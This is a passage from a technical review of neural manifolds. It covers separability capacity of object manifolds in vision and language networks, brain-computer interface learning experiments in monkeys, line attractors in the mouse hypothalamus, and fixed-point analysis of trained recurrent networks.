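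One safeguard is to look for the topology in the unlabelled states first. Another is to shift the labels in time relative to the activity and retrain. The shifted labels are as smooth as the originals, so any structure that still appears in held-out data after the shift probably comes from smoothness or from the labels themselves.

### A network trained to predict the mouse visual system

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to an artificial network that takes in video and predicts the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex. The network has a feedforward encoder, then a recurrent module, then a readout fitted separately to each mouse. They presented moving gratings, dots and lines to the network and compared its activity with recordings from mouse retina and primary visual cortex.

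They averaged four alignment scores: RSA, CCA, how well weighted sums of the network's units predict the activity of real neurons, and dynamic similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the dynamics of two systems. The average similarity to visual cortex was between 0.21 and 0.32 in the encoder, 0.53 in the recurrent module and 0.48 at the output. The recurrent module also separated the stimuli best. The average is hard to interpret because each score leaves out different things, but plots of the population states gave the same ranking.

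The scores were also sometimes misleading. DSA gave a high similarity between the network's first layer and the biological data. Bertram and colleagues attribute this to the stimuli, because a moving grating repeats itself and the first layer's activity loops with it. The recurrent module also differed from the biological data, but none of the standard scores detected this. Bertram and colleagues found the difference by treating each neuron as a point, as Benas and colleagues did with grid cells, but they used the neuron's responses to the stimuli as its coordinates. In visual cortex these points formed a continuous cloud, while the network's recurrent units were arranged differently and also had different responses over time.

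In the encoder, the same analysis revealed an arm of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. In an earlier version of the work, *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) had traced this arm to the edges of the network's image maps, where the software pads the image. When they sampled units only from the centre, the arm disappeared. Every trajectory had also started with a surge that looked like shared dynamics, and this disappeared too.

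Trajectories from the retina and cortex also crossed each other more often than the network's did, mostly at the end of each trial, as activity settled. Bertram and colleagues consider recording noise and richer dynamics in the brain as possible explanations, and suggest testing their trajectory measures on synthetic data to learn what values to expect.

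## Object manifolds and how easily they can be separated

An object manifold is the set of a neural population's responses to all the views of one object. A dog's manifold, for example, contains the responses to pictures of the dog in different poses, sizes and lighting, and a cat has its own manifold. To tell the two apart, a downstream neuron has to respond one way everywhere on the dog's manifold and another way everywhere on the cat's. Position on an object manifold should therefore make no difference for this task, whereas a ring or a torus is useful because each position on it has a meaning, such as a heading or a location.

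*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) models the downstream neuron as a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the population's activity with a threshold. The boundary between its two outputs is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. Two manifolds are linearly separable if they lie entirely on opposite sides of some hyperplane.

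### Counting manifolds

Classification capacity extends this idea to many objects. Suppose a state space of N units contains P object manifolds, and all points on a manifold share a label, +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. When P is small compared with N, some hyperplane almost always separates the manifolds labeled +1 from those labeled −1. As P grows, the chance that such a hyperplane exists drops from nearly one to nearly zero, and the capacity α is the ratio P/N at which this drop occurs. Because the labels are random, a high capacity means that a linear classifier could learn almost any grouping of the objects.

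If every picture of an object evoked the same response, each manifold would be a single point. For P points without special alignments and a hyperplane through the origin, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can match is

C(P, N) = 2 [1 + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N, so the capacity for points is 2, and 1,000 units can separate 2,000 points. The transition is sharp at this size. About 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points are separable, compared with less than 2% for 2,100 points.

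At the other extreme, each manifold extends without limit in D directions. The classifier's weighted sum must then stay constant along all of them, or it would cross the threshold somewhere. With P manifolds in random orientations, this requirement uses up PD dimensions. The classifier has N − PD dimensions left, in which each manifold shrinks to a point. Applying the rule for points gives

P = 2(N − PD), so α = P/N = 1/(D + ½)

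For N = 1,000 and D = 10, P is 95.2. As a check, 95 such manifolds use up 950 dimensions, and the remaining 50 are enough to separate about 100 points.

### Radius, dimension and correlation

Real object manifolds lie between these limits. *Linear readout of object manifolds*, a 2016 paper by the same researchers, extended the theory of points to simple shapes such as line segments. Their later theory covers any shape and is easiest to apply to balls. The table uses balls with D = 10, and R is their radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin.

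| Radius R | Manifolds that 1,000 units can separate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,260 |
| 0.2 | 850 |
| 0.5 | 360 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 120 |
| unlimited | 95 |

Even a radius of 0.1 reduces the capacity by more than a third. A typical hyperplane is tilted relative to all D directions of a ball, and the effects of these directions add up, so for small balls the capacity depends on R√D. With D = 100, a radius of 0.1 reduces the number of balls that can be separated to about 525.

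Chung and colleagues defined a radius and a dimension for irregular manifolds using the points that fix the position of the hyperplane. Each manifold contributes at most one such anchor point. If we change the labels or move the other manifolds, the anchor point of the dog manifold shifts to another part of that manifold. The radius measures how far the anchor points lie from the manifold's centre, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread over. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the radius as a noise-to-signal ratio.

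This dimension depends on the size of the manifold as well as its shape. Chung and colleagues give the example of ellipsoids with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. The dimension is about 14 when the ellipsoids are small, because anchor points then lie mostly along the long axes, and approaches 200 as they grow. For manifolds that are not small, the capacity is roughly

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

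These results assume that the manifolds are randomly placed and oriented. If their centres cluster, capacity falls. For example, if animals form one cluster and vehicles another, it is easy to separate animals from vehicles but hard to separate dogs and trucks from cats and cars, and random labels usually require groupings that split the clusters. Correlation between the directions in which manifolds vary raises capacity. If all the unlimited manifolds extended in the same 10 directions, the classifier would lose only 10 dimensions, and 1,000 units could separate 1,980 manifolds instead of 95.

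### Deep networks for images and words

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to networks that classify photographs. They collected each layer's activity in response to many example images from each of 50 categories. The categories were no more separable than random groupings of the same images in the pixels, but their capacity was about ten times that of the random groupings in the last layers. Capacity rose very little across the layers of untrained networks with the same architecture, so most of the gain came from training.

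In AlexNet, an early network of this kind, the manifolds' dimension fell overall from above 80 to about 20, though it rose in some intermediate layers, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the approximate formula, the lower dimension multiplies capacity by 4 and the smaller radius multiplies it by about 1.7. The lower dimension alone would give 59% of the final capacity, close to the 55% that Cohen and colleagues found in the last layers with a more exact calculation. The manifolds' centres also became less correlated with each other in deeper layers, but only in trained networks.

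Cohen and colleagues also changed the manifolds directly. Capacity fell when they enlarged the manifolds around their centres and rose when they moved the centres to random positions. These interventions confirm that the geometry determines the capacity, but they don't test whether the network's own outputs depend on that geometry.

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) extended the analysis to early transformers, including BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. Here a manifold consisted of the model's responses to 50 occurrences of the same word, or to 50 words of the same type, such as proper nouns. Capacity increased from layer to layer when the word was hidden and the model had to infer it, as in the vision networks, but decreased when the word was visible. A visible word is already identifiable from its input vector, and later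 layers mix in information about its context. Separability therefore doesn't always increase with depth.

### When tighter manifolds transfer worse

The original theory is exact only when there are very many units and manifolds. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity estimates became stable with about 50 objects, but animal experiments often use far fewer. *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning* applied the measure to two sounds and included animals with as few as five neurons recorded together. A capacity value from so little data can be used to compare how well the two clouds of responses separate in different animals, but it is hard to interpret as a count of manifolds per neuron.

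A newer version called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) is designed for finite data. It projects the manifolds onto random subspaces and finds the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions in which they remain separable at least half the time. Capacity is then the number of manifolds divided by the critical dimension. The new formula is

α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²) / D

where Ψ is a factor between 0 and 1 called the utility.

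Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, used GLUE to predict how well image networks transfer to new categories. They trained networks of five architectures on one set of categories, then tested how well a linear classifier could separate new categories using the networks' features. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the training categories differed widely on the new ones. Networks whose manifolds for the training categories had lower dimension and lower utility did worse on the new categories.

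Chou and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 published architectures, each available in an older and a newer version. The newer versions were more accurate on the original task, but the older version transferred better when its manifolds had higher dimension and utility than the newer version's. They attribute the poor transfer to overspecialised features. A network can make familiar categories easier to separate by removing variation within them, but some of that variation may distinguish new categories. The evidence is a correlation across networks, since Chou and colleagues did not alter the manifolds and measure transfer again.

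### When the variable itself matters

Linear separability is most relevant to the last step of a classifier, where the network applies a weighted sum to its final layer. Even there, random labels are only a rough model of the task. Half of them are positive, whereas a unit that detects one category in a thousand should give a positive answer for only that one. For labels this sparse, Chung and colleagues' formula gives a capacity for points of about 119 instead of 2, although the gain is much smaller for large manifolds. The theory also assumes a flat boundary, but *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends it to readouts without this restriction.

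Some variation within a category also matters for classification. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, analysed overlapping categories, where some inputs are ambiguous. They showed that efficient learning stretches the representation near the boundary between categories and compresses it further away. The representation is therefore most sensitive to small differences between inputs where the category is most uncertain.

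The measure is least suitable when the task is to recover the value that varies along the manifold. The hundred sinusoidal head-direction cells described earlier form a ring in a plane. For 12 headings spaced 30 degrees apart, a straight line in that plane can separate only a run of neighbouring headings from the rest. This allows 134 of the 4,096 possible two-way labellings, or about 3%, so the ring is a poor code for arbitrary categories. But two weighted sums of the same cells give the cosine and sine of the heading exactly, and these determine the heading.

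If the tuning is so narrow that each heading activates its own separate group of cells, a linear classifier can match all 4,096 labellings. But then, as with the narrowly tuned ring earlier, distances between states no longer reflect how different two headings are. Capacity under random labels doesn't measure this loss. It also stays the same if we randomly reassign the headings to the groups, although a circuit that updates the heading depends on their order.

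Mamou and colleagues found a related problem with a numerical variable, a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. They treated each depth as a category. The capacity of these categories generally fell through the layers even when the word was hidden, unlike that of the other categories. They suggest that a measure based on classification may miss how the model represents depth.

In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) therefore replaced the labels with values. For example, each manifold contains all the responses to objects of roughly the same size, in different positions and against different backgrounds. A weighted sum of the units' activity has to come within a set tolerance of the correct size for every response. For single points and zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, so 1,000 units can fit any 1,000 values, compared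 with 2,000 random labels.

They applied this measure to recordings from macaques that viewed objects against varied backgrounds. Capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position increased from the image pixels to visual area V4, and again from V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, a later area important for recognising objects. An object's identity does not depend on these variables, yet they became easier to read out at the same stages as identity. The result agrees with earlier decoding of the same recordings.

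A representation could serve both purposes if all objects varied with size and position along the same directions, separate from those that carry identity. Cohen and colleagues raised this possibility but found that such alignment decreased after the first layers of their networks, which they had trained only to recognise objects. A network trained on recognition alone may therefore be a poor model of how the visual system handles size and position, although none of these studies compared the two using the same measure.

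Regression capacity concerns reading out a value, but many tasks require combining values. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied networks learning to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. Such networks can master their training examples long before they succeed on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Measured with GLUE, the manifolds for the 113 answers were already becoming easier to separate during the delay, while the final layer was still fitted too closely to the training examples. Accuracy alone does not reveal this progress. Chou and colleagues argue that GLUE's geometric components can also distinguish some mechanisms from others. But GLUE uses none of the task's arithmetic, so to find out how a network adds, researchers still have to examine how its states change when either number changes.

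## Are neural manifolds mechanisms or summaries?

Researchers largely agree that the joint activity of neurons in many populations lies near a surface with few intrinsic dimensions. They disagree about whether this surface is part of how the circuit works or only a compact description of the recordings. Classification capacity raises a similar doubt, because it measures what a downstream neuron could read out from a population, whether or not any neuron in the brain does so.

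### Positions in the debate

Mark Humphries distinguished two readings in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020). The weak reading is that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of complicated data, while the strong reading is that it shows how neural circuits compute. He warned that innocent-looking choices in the analysis can make either reading appear true, and he suggested that both may hold in the brain.

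*Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* makes a similar distinction. In the descriptive view, the latent variables z are just weighted sums of the recorded rates x:

z = Gx

In the other view, the latent dynamics are more fundamental. We could write this as a rule for how z changes over time, with the neurons' rates determined by z as x = Cz. But if activity lies exactly in the subspace, both views' equations hold at once, so we can't tell from a good fit which view is right.

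Perich and Narain are realists about neural manifolds, which they say describe "a meaningful biological entity". In The Transmitter, Perich accepts that the neuron is a fundamental computational unit, but argues that the processes behind behaviour exist only at the population level. He compares this to summarising an article, which nobody would do by listing the definition of each word. Juan Gallego also argues, on the podcast Brain Inspired, that manifolds are real and have causal power.

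Langdon and colleagues call a manifold without a known circuit "only a descriptive model" that can't generate testable predictions until researchers link it to causes. Recordings do not reveal which circuit produced the activity, and a wiring diagram limits the possible activity without determining it. Langdon and colleagues therefore want researchers to study manifolds and circuits together.

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree along similar lines. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism. By this standard, a principal component that fits the data well may explain nothing. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguish explanations based on particular neurons and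 their connections from those based on movement through a population's state space. They prefer the second kind for cognition and treat the details of single neurons as secondary.

A position on a manifold is a pattern of neural activity, not a separate thing that acts on the neurons, but it can still be the variable that determines the activity's effects. If a muscle responds only to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, as in the earlier example of output-null activity, the sum explains the muscle's response better than either rate alone. If it also mattered which neuron fired the extra spikes, the sum would leave out part of the cause. Whether a manifold is a mechanism in this sense depends on how downstream responses change when an experimenter changes the activity.

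### Four premises

The case for treating a manifold as a mechanism needs four premises, each with its own test:

1. Activity stays in a small part of state space. To test this, researchers can vary the animal's behaviour and surroundings widely and see whether activity still stays there.
2. The network keeps it there, rather than the task or a shared input. Researchers can remove the input, or reward the animal for producing activity elsewhere.
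3. A push along the manifold persists, and a push off it decays. Researchers can stimulate chosen neurons and watch what happens afterwards.
4. Behaviour or other brain areas depend on the position. Researchers can move the state and check whether behaviour changes as the new position predicts.

The third premise describes a continuous attractor. Activity in motor cortex is supposed to keep changing, so the equivalent claim there is that it returns to the circuit's usual dynamics after a disturbance.

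A manifold that meets only the first premise is a summary. Simple tasks and smooth signals can also make activity look low-dimensional, as earlier sections explained. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions structured connections as another possible reason and describes the question as open.

High-dimensional activity doesn't rule out a low-dimensional mechanism. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), a theoretical paper close to the strong reading, argues that low-dimensional computations can generate high-dimensional activity. The second premise is harder to establish, and its best-known tests use brain-computer interfaces.

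### Learning inside and outside the manifold

In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter decides how neural activity moves a cursor. The experimenter can therefore require a particular pattern of activity and see whether the animal can produce it. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85 to 91 units (spikes from single electrodes, each of which may pick up several cells) in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets.

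Each day began with a calibration, in which the researchers used factor analysis to find a flat ten-dimensional space that they called the intrinsic manifold. Factor analysis separates the variation that units share from the variation specific to each unit. The researchers then chose an intuitive mapping from this space to the cursor's velocity. After a few hundred trials, they changed the mapping in one of two ways.

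A simplified case with three units shows the difference. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the units' activities relative to their average rates. Suppose units 1 and 3 always rise and fall by the same amount, while unit 2 varies independently, so all the states lie in the plane x₁ = x₃. The cursor's upward velocity is initially x₁ + x₃.

- In a within-manifold perturbation, the velocity might become x₂. The monkey has to use a different pattern, but one that it already produces.
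- In an outside-manifold perturbation, the velocity might become x₁ − x₃. This is zero everywhere on the plane, so the cursor won't move until the monkey breaks the link between units 1 and 3.

The real perturbations were less extreme, and the cursor still moved under both kinds. The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. They regained good control under within-manifold perturbations but still performed poorly under outside-manifold ones. When the original mapping returned, the monkeys briefly performed badly after within-manifold perturbations, a sign that they had learned something they now had to undo. They showed no such after-effect following outside-manifold perturbations.

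Sadtler and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the difference. The two kinds of perturbation caused similar initial losses, rotated the control space by similar angles and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. The monkeys hardly moved their hands in either case. The analysis may have understated the difference, because it excluded sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials. For one monkey, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only 2 of 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped trying because the mapping was too hard, the exclusions removed some of the worst failures.

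The result also counts against part of Langdon and colleagues' criticism. Sadtler and colleagues didn't know how the recorded neurons were connected. They used only each morning's shared activity to predict which mappings would be easy to learn, and they were right on average. Researchers can therefore use a manifold to make testable predictions without knowing the circuit.

But the experiment changed how activity was mapped to reward and did not directly change the activity. It shows that activity stayed within the manifold even when leaving would have earned more reward, so the original task can't be the whole explanation. It does not show what kept the activity there, which could be connections within motor cortex, limits on the signals that reach it, or a learning process that searches mainly among familiar patterns. The manifold was a flat subspace whose estimated dimension ranged from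 4 to 16 across days. Sadtler and colleagues said they could not determine the true dimension of motor cortex, which probably depends on what the animal is doing.

### Old patterns, then new ones

In *Learning by neural reassociation* (2018), Matthew Golub and colleagues examined how activity changed during successful within-manifold learning. The monkey used a fixed repertoire of patterns and assigned them to different movements, although it could in principle have found the best patterns for the new mapping anywhere in the manifold. If a pattern that used to accompany leftward movements now moved the cursor up, the monkey started to use it for upward movements. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) calls this recycling. The strategy is quick, but it limits how good the monkey's control can become. It also means that the population does not readily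 produce many of the states in the ten-dimensional manifold, so the manifold overstates what is possible in the short term.

Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that monkeys might be able to learn outside-manifold mappings over several days. Emily Oby and colleagues confirmed this in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019). With days of practice, monkeys learned to control the cursor under these mappings and produced activity patterns outside their earlier repertoire. Because only the recorded activity moves the cursor, the researchers could show that the new patterns caused the improvement.

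One interpretation is that new patterns need new connections, which take time to form. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) reports a mathematical study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar that supports this. In their analysis, a network can easily recombine its existing base patterns, but adding a new one requires "a massive—if not complete—rewiring". If so, the manifold reflects the network's connections at a given time, as the second premise requires.

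The multi-day result also complicates the definition of a manifold as the set of possible states, because a state that is impossible today may be possible next week. The definition therefore needs a timescale, and a claim about a brain area's manifold is hard to refute without one.

### Paths that run only one way

The learning experiments tested whether the population could reach certain states. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could pass through its usual states in a different order.

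Monkeys used their neural activity to move a cursor back and forth between two targets. With an intuitive mapping from activity to cursor, the outward and return paths looked much alike, but in another projection of the same activity they were clearly separate curves. When the researchers used this projection to drive the cursor, the monkeys could see the separation, but the paths kept their shape. The researchers then challenged the monkeys to follow one of the paths backwards, and the cursor tended to start along its natural path before hooking back towards the target. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the monkeys failed to change the sequence of neural activity even with visual feedback and the promise of a reward.

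A reversed path contains the same states as the original, so it stays on the manifold, and the manifold's shape can't explain the failure. The constraint must be on the flow, or how activity moves between states. A constraint on flow is closer to a mechanism than a constraint on which states occur is, because it specifies what happens next.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) calls the result a direct causal test and notes that extended practice did not help. Orsborn's *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025) concludes only that these dynamics cannot change rapidly. Since outside-manifold patterns appeared after days of training, the failure to reverse a path may not be permanent either. As in the 2014 study, the researchers changed what the monkeys had to do, but did not push the neurons into a new state to see where the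 activity went.

The people whom Yin and colleagues studied could hold motor cortex activity nearly still for as long as a slow cursor needed. This may be compatible with the monkeys' inflexibility, because the two experiments tested different things. Inputs might be able to slow or stop the neural state but not reverse it. Yin and colleagues also conclude that the change from a moving to a steady state is better described as a change in speed than as a collapse of rotational dynamics. So the speed of the flow may be easy to change even though its direction is hard to change. Nobody has yet tested control of both speed and direction in the same subjects.

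### Is the limit in motor cortex or its inputs?

Monkeys learned some within-manifold mappings much better than others, and geometry alone did not explain the differences. In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026) used artificial recurrent networks to look for another explanation. The paper is a preprint, published with reviews by the journal eLife, and contains no new animal experiments.

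They trained networks to move a cursor to eight targets with feedback about its position. Seven or eight principal components captured most of the task-related activity. They then switched the mapping, as Sadtler and colleagues had, and retrained only the weights on the networks' inputs. Retraining recovered a median of 90% of the lost hit rate for within-manifold mappings and 40% for outside-manifold ones. The networks also learned the within-manifold mappings about twice as fast. Activity stayed in the original manifold throughout, as it had in the monkeys.

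When the researchers retrained the recurrent connections instead, the networks learned both kinds of mapping almost perfectly, and their activity changed much more. The difference did not depend on having more weights to adjust, but it disappeared in networks with restricted recurrent connections, which had about as many adjustable weights as the input connections. Since monkeys struggle with outside-manifold mappings and keep their old activity patterns, Gurnani and colleagues conclude that fast learning probably changes the signals arriving in motor cortex, not the connections within it.

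They explain the remaining differences between mappings by controllability, which is how easily inputs can steer the state in a given direction. If an input moves the state by one unit along one direction but only 0.1 along another, moving equally far in the second direction takes ten times as much input. Inputs also have to be stronger when they work against the existing flow. The subspace that inputs could steer most easily overlapped with the within-manifold mappings 71% as much as it did with the intuitive mapping, and with the outside-manifold mappings only 29% as much.

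A statistical model using controllability and the change in the feedback-driven flow explained about 52% of the variation in learning speed, compared with 19 to 26% for models based on geometry. This comparison favours the dynamical explanation, but the researchers could measure the change in flow only after the network had learned, so the model could not predict learning speed in advance. Feedback also explains only part of the learning, since networks that could retrain their feedback weights but not their other input weights recovered little, with medians of 22% for within-manifold mappings and 16% for outside-manifold ones.

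Gurnani and colleagues also cite earlier modeling studies that allowed recurrent connections to change. These studies attributed the difficulty of learning outside-manifold mappings to inaccurate error signals, larger required changes in synapses, or weaker learning signals. In all of these accounts, the difficulty comes partly from how the network learns, so a failure to learn a pattern does not prove that the circuit can't produce it.

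If Gurnani and colleagues are right, the second premise needs rewording for motor cortex, because the network that imposes the constraint includes the areas that send input to motor cortex. They propose testing this by looking for changes in those upstream signals during fast learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* suggests another experiment, in which the decoder keeps adapting but uses a fixed estimate of the manifold. The paper predicts that this would impair recovery from outside-manifold perturbations, which in its model depends on tracking a slowly changing manifold.

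### Pushing activity along a line

Testing the third premise directly requires control over individual neurons. In flies, researchers have used light to set a new heading in the compass ring. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair et al., 2024) reports a comparable experiment in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression.

Earlier work had found that neural activity in part of the hypothalamus moves slowly along a line in state space as a male mouse becomes more aggressive. A mouse with its head fixed under a microscope can't fight, but many of the same neurons respond when it watches other mice fight. Vinograd and colleagues recorded this activity and fitted a model that divides state space into regions, each with its own linear dynamics. The model had a slow dimension along the line and a faster one at right angles to it. The researchers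 could then identify the neurons that contributed most to each dimension.

After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used patterned light to stimulate five slow-dimension neurons at a time for two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. In eight mice, activity jumped up along the line, fell back slightly, and stayed above its starting level. The next pulse moved it further. The population was therefore adding up the pulses, as an integrator should. When they stimulated five fast-dimension neurons in seven mice, activity briefly left the line, then returned close to where it had been.

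They also moved the state up the line and then pushed it off sideways. It returned to its new position rather than to the original baseline. This is better evidence than a sideways push alone, because activity in almost any stable network eventually returns to its resting state.

Stimulation stopped moving the state after the third pulse. A gradual leak would not by itself produce such a sharp limit. The fourth pulse should still raise the peak by about 55% as much as the first if activity faded with a time constant of 100 seconds, and by about 30% as much if the time constant were 50 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line occupies only a finite part of state space. The stimulated cells, or the calcium indicator, may also have been close to their maximum.

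#### One cell's memory or the network's?

Any experiment of this kind is open to an objection. The researchers chose the first group of neurons because their activity was slow and the second because it was fast. If some cells stay active longer than others because of their own chemistry, stimulating the two groups would give the same two results without any attractor.

Vinograd and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When mice were alone in their cages, the two groups' activity decayed at similar rates. Slow-dimension neurons that the light did not target also accumulated activity over successive pulses, even after the researchers excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target. When they stimulated one slow-dimension neuron at a time, other neurons in the same group responded, but fast-dimension neurons hardly did. About 36% of the pairs within the slow group had a stronger influence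 than any pair linking the two groups. Across eight mice, the strength of this influence was closely related to how slowly activity faded while the mouse watched a fight (r² = 0.87).

These results point to interactions between the neurons, but probably not to the fast synapses in the standard ring model. In the researchers' simulations, only slow chemical signals lasting around 20 seconds could produce the observed persistence. A simple linear model shows why such signals help. If feedback replaces a fraction w of the activity through a signal with time constant τₛ, the network's time constant is

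τ = τₛ / (1 − w)

To reach a network time constant of 100 seconds, a network with a 20-second signal needs a feedback strength of w = 0.8, while one with a fast synapse (τₛ = 0.1 seconds) needs w = 0.999. Reducing the feedback by 1% lowers the first network's time constant from 100 to 96 seconds and the second's to about 9 seconds. Increasing it by 1% makes the fast network unstable. Feedback therefore needs much less precise tuning when signals are slow, although much of the memory then comes from the signal itself and less from the feedback.

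In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) found a similar line in female mice during mating. In three freely moving mice, they briefly inhibited the network with light, which pushed activity off the line, and the activity then returned to the nearest stable point. They did not push activity along the line, so they ran only half of the test. The line depended on hormones and disappeared when females were not receptive. A manifold can therefore appear and disappear within days in the same neurons, so it depends on a circuit's current state as well as its anatomy.

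### Decoding a variable doesn't show that the brain uses it

In Liu and colleagues' data, position along the line correlated with how receptive the female was. In many other studies, researchers train a decoder to estimate a variable from the population state and treat its success as evidence that the population represents the variable for some purpose. But a decoder can use any combination of neurons, including combinations that the brain's own connections don't read out.

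Suppose a monkey reaches left or right towards a red or green target. Let c be the movement command and r the colour, each either +1 or −1, and let two neurons fire at

x₁ = 20 + 5c + 5r

x₂ = 20 + 5c − 5r

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals 10r, so a decoder can recover the colour perfectly. But a muscle that responds to the sum x₁ + x₂ receives 40 + 10c whatever the colour, because changing the colour shifts the activity only along an output-null direction.

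Correlations with behaviour can't show whether the brain uses a decoded variable to produce that behaviour. If a monkey usually reaches right for red targets, the decoded colour will predict the direction of its reach even if it doesn't drive the movement. An experimenter can find this out only by changing the activity, because shifting the decoded colour alone would then leave the movement unchanged.

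A test of whether an animal uses a manifold should predict a specific change in behaviour. If an animal steers by a neural compass, moving the compass's bump of activity by 90 degrees should send the animal about 90 degrees off course. Silencing the whole population is a weaker test because it can disrupt behaviour for many reasons. Such a disruption shows that the animal needs the neurons, but not that it uses the position of their activity on the manifold.

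Brain-computer interfaces pass this test trivially because the experimenter makes the cursor's movement depend on the population state. These experiments can therefore show which states and sequences of states a monkey can produce, but not how the spinal cord uses motor cortex activity during an ordinary reach.

In the hypothalamus experiment, moving activity along the line did not visibly change the mouse's behaviour. This isn't strong evidence against a role in aggression, because a head-fixed mouse with no opponent has few ways to show aggression, and the researchers stimulated only five neurons at a time. But the experiment leaves the fourth premise untested. Vinograd and colleagues argue indirectly that stronger interactions between the neurons may underlie greater aggression, because mice with stronger interactions had more stable lines, and an earlier study had found that mice with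 more stable lines were more aggressive.

Two correlations don't always imply a third. If all the measurements had come from the same mice, an r² of 0.87 for the first correlation and above 0.13 for the second would guarantee a positive correlation between interactions and aggression. But the earlier measurements came from other mice, which were free to move and fight. Even a firm correlation would not show that moving the state up the line makes a mouse more aggressive. The missing experiment is to stimulate the same neurons in a mouse that can attack and measure whether it attacks sooner or for longer.

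### How the evidence compares across systems

No system discussed so far has equally strong evidence for every premise, and the gaps differ from one to another.

| System | Activity stays in a small region | The network keeps it there | Pushes along persist, pushes off decay | Behaviour depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly compass | Yes, a single bump on a ring | Strong support from wiring and stimulation | Yes, both | Some support: disrupting the cells impairs orientation memory |
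| Mouse head-direction cells | Yes, in waking and REM sleep | Likely, but the attractor may be upstream | Return to the ring seen only after natural departures | Not tested by the recordings |
| Grid cells | Yes, a torus in most modules | Disputed for the open box; sleep favours an attractor somewhere | Not tested | Not tested by the recordings |
| Monkey motor cortex | Yes, in laboratory tasks | Partly: hard to leave within hours, but inputs may set the limit | No direct push; monkeys could not reverse natural paths | True by design for a cursor; mostly correlational for the arm |
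| Hypothalamus, male mice | Approximately, near a line | Good support from untargeted neurons | Yes, both | Not established: no visible change in behaviour |
| Hypothalamus, female mice | Approximately, near a line, when receptive | Some support, but shared input remains possible | Return after a push off; no push along | Correlation with receptivity only |

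## Rings and tori in trained recurrent networks

Most of the gaps in the table are experiments that nobody has managed to do in an animal. They are easy in an artificial recurrent network, because researchers can read every weight, set the state to any value and watch how it changes. Recurrent networks are also the artificial systems closest to the attractor models, since their state feeds back on itself. Theorists chose the connections in those models to produce a ring or a torus. A trained network's connections come from learning a task, so researchers can test whether learning to track a heading or a position is enough to produce such a structure.

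### Learning to add up velocities

A network trained to track heading receives the angular velocity at each step and learns to output the cosine and sine of the current heading. A network trained to track position follows a simulated animal as it wanders around a square arena, usually with sides of 2.2 metres. It receives the starting position and then only velocities, so it has to add up the movements in its own state, which is called path integration.

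The learning algorithm, backpropagation through time, runs the network along a whole path and compares its outputs with the targets. It then works backwards through the steps to calculate how each weight affected the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The experimenter specifies the outputs but not the states that produce them.

The outputs can encode position in several ways, for example as two coordinates or as the activity of a population of units resembling place cells, each most active at its own preferred location. Much of the dispute over grid cells is about this choice.

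### Finding the states that stay put

The standard way to examine a trained network comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013). With the input held constant, each step turns a state h into a new state F(h). A fixed point satisfies F(h) = h, so researchers start from many states that the network visits and search nearby for minima of

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

If q reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If the minimum is small but not zero, it is a slow point.

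To see what happens near such a point, they calculate the matrix of derivatives of F there. Each step multiplies any small displacement by this matrix. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to less than 1% of its original size in seven steps. If the eigenvalue is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 steps. On a ring attractor, the direction along the ring has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which corresponds to the zero eigenvalue in the earlier continuous-time equations.

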